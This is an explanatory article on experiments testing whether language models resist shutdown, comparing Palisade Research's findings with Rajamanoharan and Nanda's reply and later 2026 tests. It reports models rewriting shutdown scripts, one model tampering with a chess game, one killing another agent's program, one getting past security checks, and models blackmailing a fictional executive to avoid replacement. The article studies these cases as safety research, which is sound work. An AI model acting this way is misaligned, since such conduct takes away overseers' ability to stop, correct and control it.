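Some language models have interfered with a shutdown to finish a list of mathematics problems. Most of them rarely did so when clearly instructed to allow it. This suggests that they were mainly trying to complete the task, and gives little support to the idea that they have a separate drive to survive. The problems needed only routine calculation, so the experiments are indirect evidence about systems that look for new mathematics.

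### Palisade's shutdown experiment

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Each model worked through simple problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, it received a notice that the computer would shut down once it asked for the next problem. It could then ask for the problem and let the shutdown happen, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. The model submits all its answers together at the end, according to BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an account of a small replication. A shutdown partway through therefore also loses the answers it has already worked out.

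OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", and three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never interfered, with or without it.

Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model can't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade therefore tried clearer wordings, including one that told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task. OpenAI's codex-mini still interfered in 47% of those runs.

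*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that Palisade's full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, interfered with shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had only the warning. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still interfered in 67% of runs when the instruction was made clearer, and in 2% when it put the shutdown above everything else.

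The position of the instruction mattered as well as its wording. OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's standing instructions ahead of a user's message, but Schlatter and colleagues found more interference when the instruction to allow shutdown came from the developer. They could not explain this. This difference may be why *Existential Indifference* gives a peak rate of 97% for models explicitly told not to interfere, well above Grok 4's 72%.

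Palisade also made survival more prominent by warning the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Interference rose substantially in every model tested. Schlatter and colleagues accept that this could be survival-oriented behaviour, but think the models probably recognised the warning as fiction.

### Rajamanoharan and Nanda's reply

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, examined the same situation at Google DeepMind, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. A model that looked around first and then accepted the shutdown counted as a failure.

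| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if a notice came | 84% |
| That allowing the shutdown came before all other instructions, and how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. With the last two wordings, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully, over 500 runs. The clarification about how to comply was needed because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept the shutdown.

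In another version, the models received the notice only after submitting their answers. All three complied every time, even without the clearer wording. A model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist then as halfway through the problems.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also read Gemini's written reasoning. In runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote about needing to complete its main task, or at least to save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. One contributor to the discussion of the post compares this to an escape room. A player told that taking the key will end the game early may reasonably assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key anyway.

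Palisade's clearer wordings had not removed the behaviour completely. Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed in their own version of the test that these wordings worked less well, and took this as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to instructions. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports Palisade's more worrying conclusion that clearer wording "often does not eliminate" resistance and that AI models will often face conflicting instructions in real use.

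The two groups disagree less about motive. Palisade's team has since said that it never claimed the models had a general wish to survive, and that it also attributes much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete tasks. The groups still disagree about how reassuring it is that the right sentence can stop the behaviour. A developer has to think of that sentence beforehand, and no failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

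BlueDot Impact's replication supports both sets of findings on a small scale. o4-mini interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs when given Palisade's instruction to allow it, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It didn't interfere in any of 100 runs when the wording was based on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's.

### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models behave similarly. In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran a test much like Palisade's, giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 a series of mathematics problems and a shutdown warning. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* reports that the model interfered with the shutdown in 39% of runs when it was given only a warning, and in 2.56% when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

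Fangcun also saw behaviour closer to resource-seeking. During a separate long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* quotes Fangcun as saying that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

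DeepSeek commissioned a separate assessment of its larger V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the fee did not depend on the results and that DeepSeek could not revise them. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports a 40% interference rate in tests without added guardrails. This is a secondary report, but its figure is close to Fangcun's for the smaller model.

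The broadest test used programming and command-line work instead of mathematics. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of partly completed tasks and gave each model a way to check that a request was genuine. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task, and Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any model, at 11.7%. These rates aren't comparable with Palisade's, because a model that kept working counted as a failure even if it did nothing to prevent the shutdown.

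One of the seven models was Claude Fable 5, which found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It almost always stopped when it could check the request. When it couldn't, it failed to stop in 23% of the command-line tests. But it ignored 31 of 32 fake requests that Biyani and colleagues planted in files, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them. Some apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be sensible caution about who is giving the order.

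### Tampering with a chess game

Researchers instructed reasoning models to win against a strong chess engine, and the models had access to the computer running the game. Some of them tampered with the game instead of playing it. A chess engine such as AlphaZero can't do this, however strong it becomes, because its search covers only legal moves, not changes to the record of the board.

AlphaZero and the reasoning models both try to win, but they differ in the actions they can take. A theorem prover that can only submit Lean tactics is restricted in the way AlphaZero is, while an agent with a command line has the wider range of actions that the reasoning models had. The good behaviour of chess engines is therefore almost no evidence of how a general language model would behave while working on a theorem.

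### Unrequested actions in long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture acted against its instructions and got round restrictions on what it could access during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately, and later restored limited use.

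None of the incidents is described as part of the work on the conjecture. In one, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only on an internal channel. It instead followed the exercise's public rules, which called for a public submission, and spent an hour getting past a restriction where earlier models had given up. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve, and kept trying after a security check blocked it.

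The persistence that helps with hard problems also made this model more likely to keep trying when it met a restriction. Poor memory for instructions seems to have contributed too. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember improved their behaviour. But forgetting can't explain the incident with the private solutions, because the model wrote that it was trying to get past the check.

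A later case involved an actual shutdown. According to 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an internal OpenAI model working as a research assistant read that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned the researcher, asked for a missing access key and moved its work to the new system. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI safety researcher, did not consider this misaligned, but he warned that a model that prepares for shutdowns could make other incidents more serious. The same actions would make sense for a model whose only goal was to keep the work going.

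The published records of long mathematics runs contain less on this subject. In Claude's August run on the zeta function, the known departures from instructions were mathematical. This is weak evidence that nothing unwanted happened, because Claude wrote the main account to explain how it found the proof. Claude also had little reason to resist anyone, since its supervisor kept encouraging it to continue. Outsiders can't look for unrequested actions in the work on the Riemann proof without Alpöge's prompts.

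### Survival, the task or a misreading?

The shutdown results have three main explanations. The models may have a drive to survive, they may be pursuing the assigned task so strongly that it outweighs other instructions, or they may have misread the instructions.

Self-preservation explains the mathematics experiments least well. The models stopped resisting once they had finished their work, and the threat of being wiped made no difference when the instructions were clear. A reader of Palisade's post found something similar. The reader suspected that the models were acting as if an automatic grader were still scoring them, and rewrote the prompt so that a model earned points for allowing the shutdown once it received the notice. Interference fell to 1 run in 400, and rose only to 4 in 400 when the models were warned that they would never run again. However, the reader had developed the prompt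 on two of the three models tested.

The best evidence for a survival drive comes from outside mathematics. In the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, a reader quotes an Anthropic study in which most models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, poor reasoning and distrust of the scenario. It is hard to explain this result as an attempt to finish a task, so a survival drive remains possible in some settings.

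Misreading explains much of Gemini's behaviour, since the behaviour stopped when Gemini was given a clearer order of priorities. It doesn't explain Grok 4's behaviour as well, because Grok 4 interfered in 67% of runs even after Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown if that interrupted the task. It also doesn't fit some of the failures that Biyani and colleagues recorded, in which a model confirmed that a request was genuine but kept working, citing unfinished work. They found the fewest failures when the model was told that the task had been cancelled, as one would expect if the task were the main reason to continue. However, a model's stated reasons are not always its real ones, and the cancellation notice did not explicitly order the model to shut down.

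Pursuit of the task is therefore the best single explanation, though misreading accounts for a good part of the results. To separate these two from a drive to survive, researchers could give a model a long proof to find, tell it clearly that a shutdown takes priority, and check that it can repeat this correctly. The model would also have to believe that the shutdown was real. If it still resists while the proof is unfinished but accepts a shutdown when an identical copy will take over, it is pursuing the task. If it resists even then, or after it has delivered the proof, that would be good evidence of a drive to survive. If it complies in all these cases but resists when the priorities are unclear, misreading is the likely cause.

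Thorstad gives several good reasons not to infer a large danger from Palisade's study. It tested one task in which nothing serious was at stake, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4. But models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek have all shown resistance when given only a warning.

Ruling out a survival drive would not refute the theory of instrumental goals, which predicts that a system will avoid shutdown because it would prevent the system from completing its task. In the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one side argues that the experiments are an early example of the danger, because almost any task could give a system the same reason to avoid shutdown. The other side replies that a goal from the prompt is much safer than one a model carries from task to task, because the prompt can also rank obedience above the task. That safety depends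 on whether models keep following the ranking over long runs, and what OpenAI reported in July suggests that they can lose track of their instructions.
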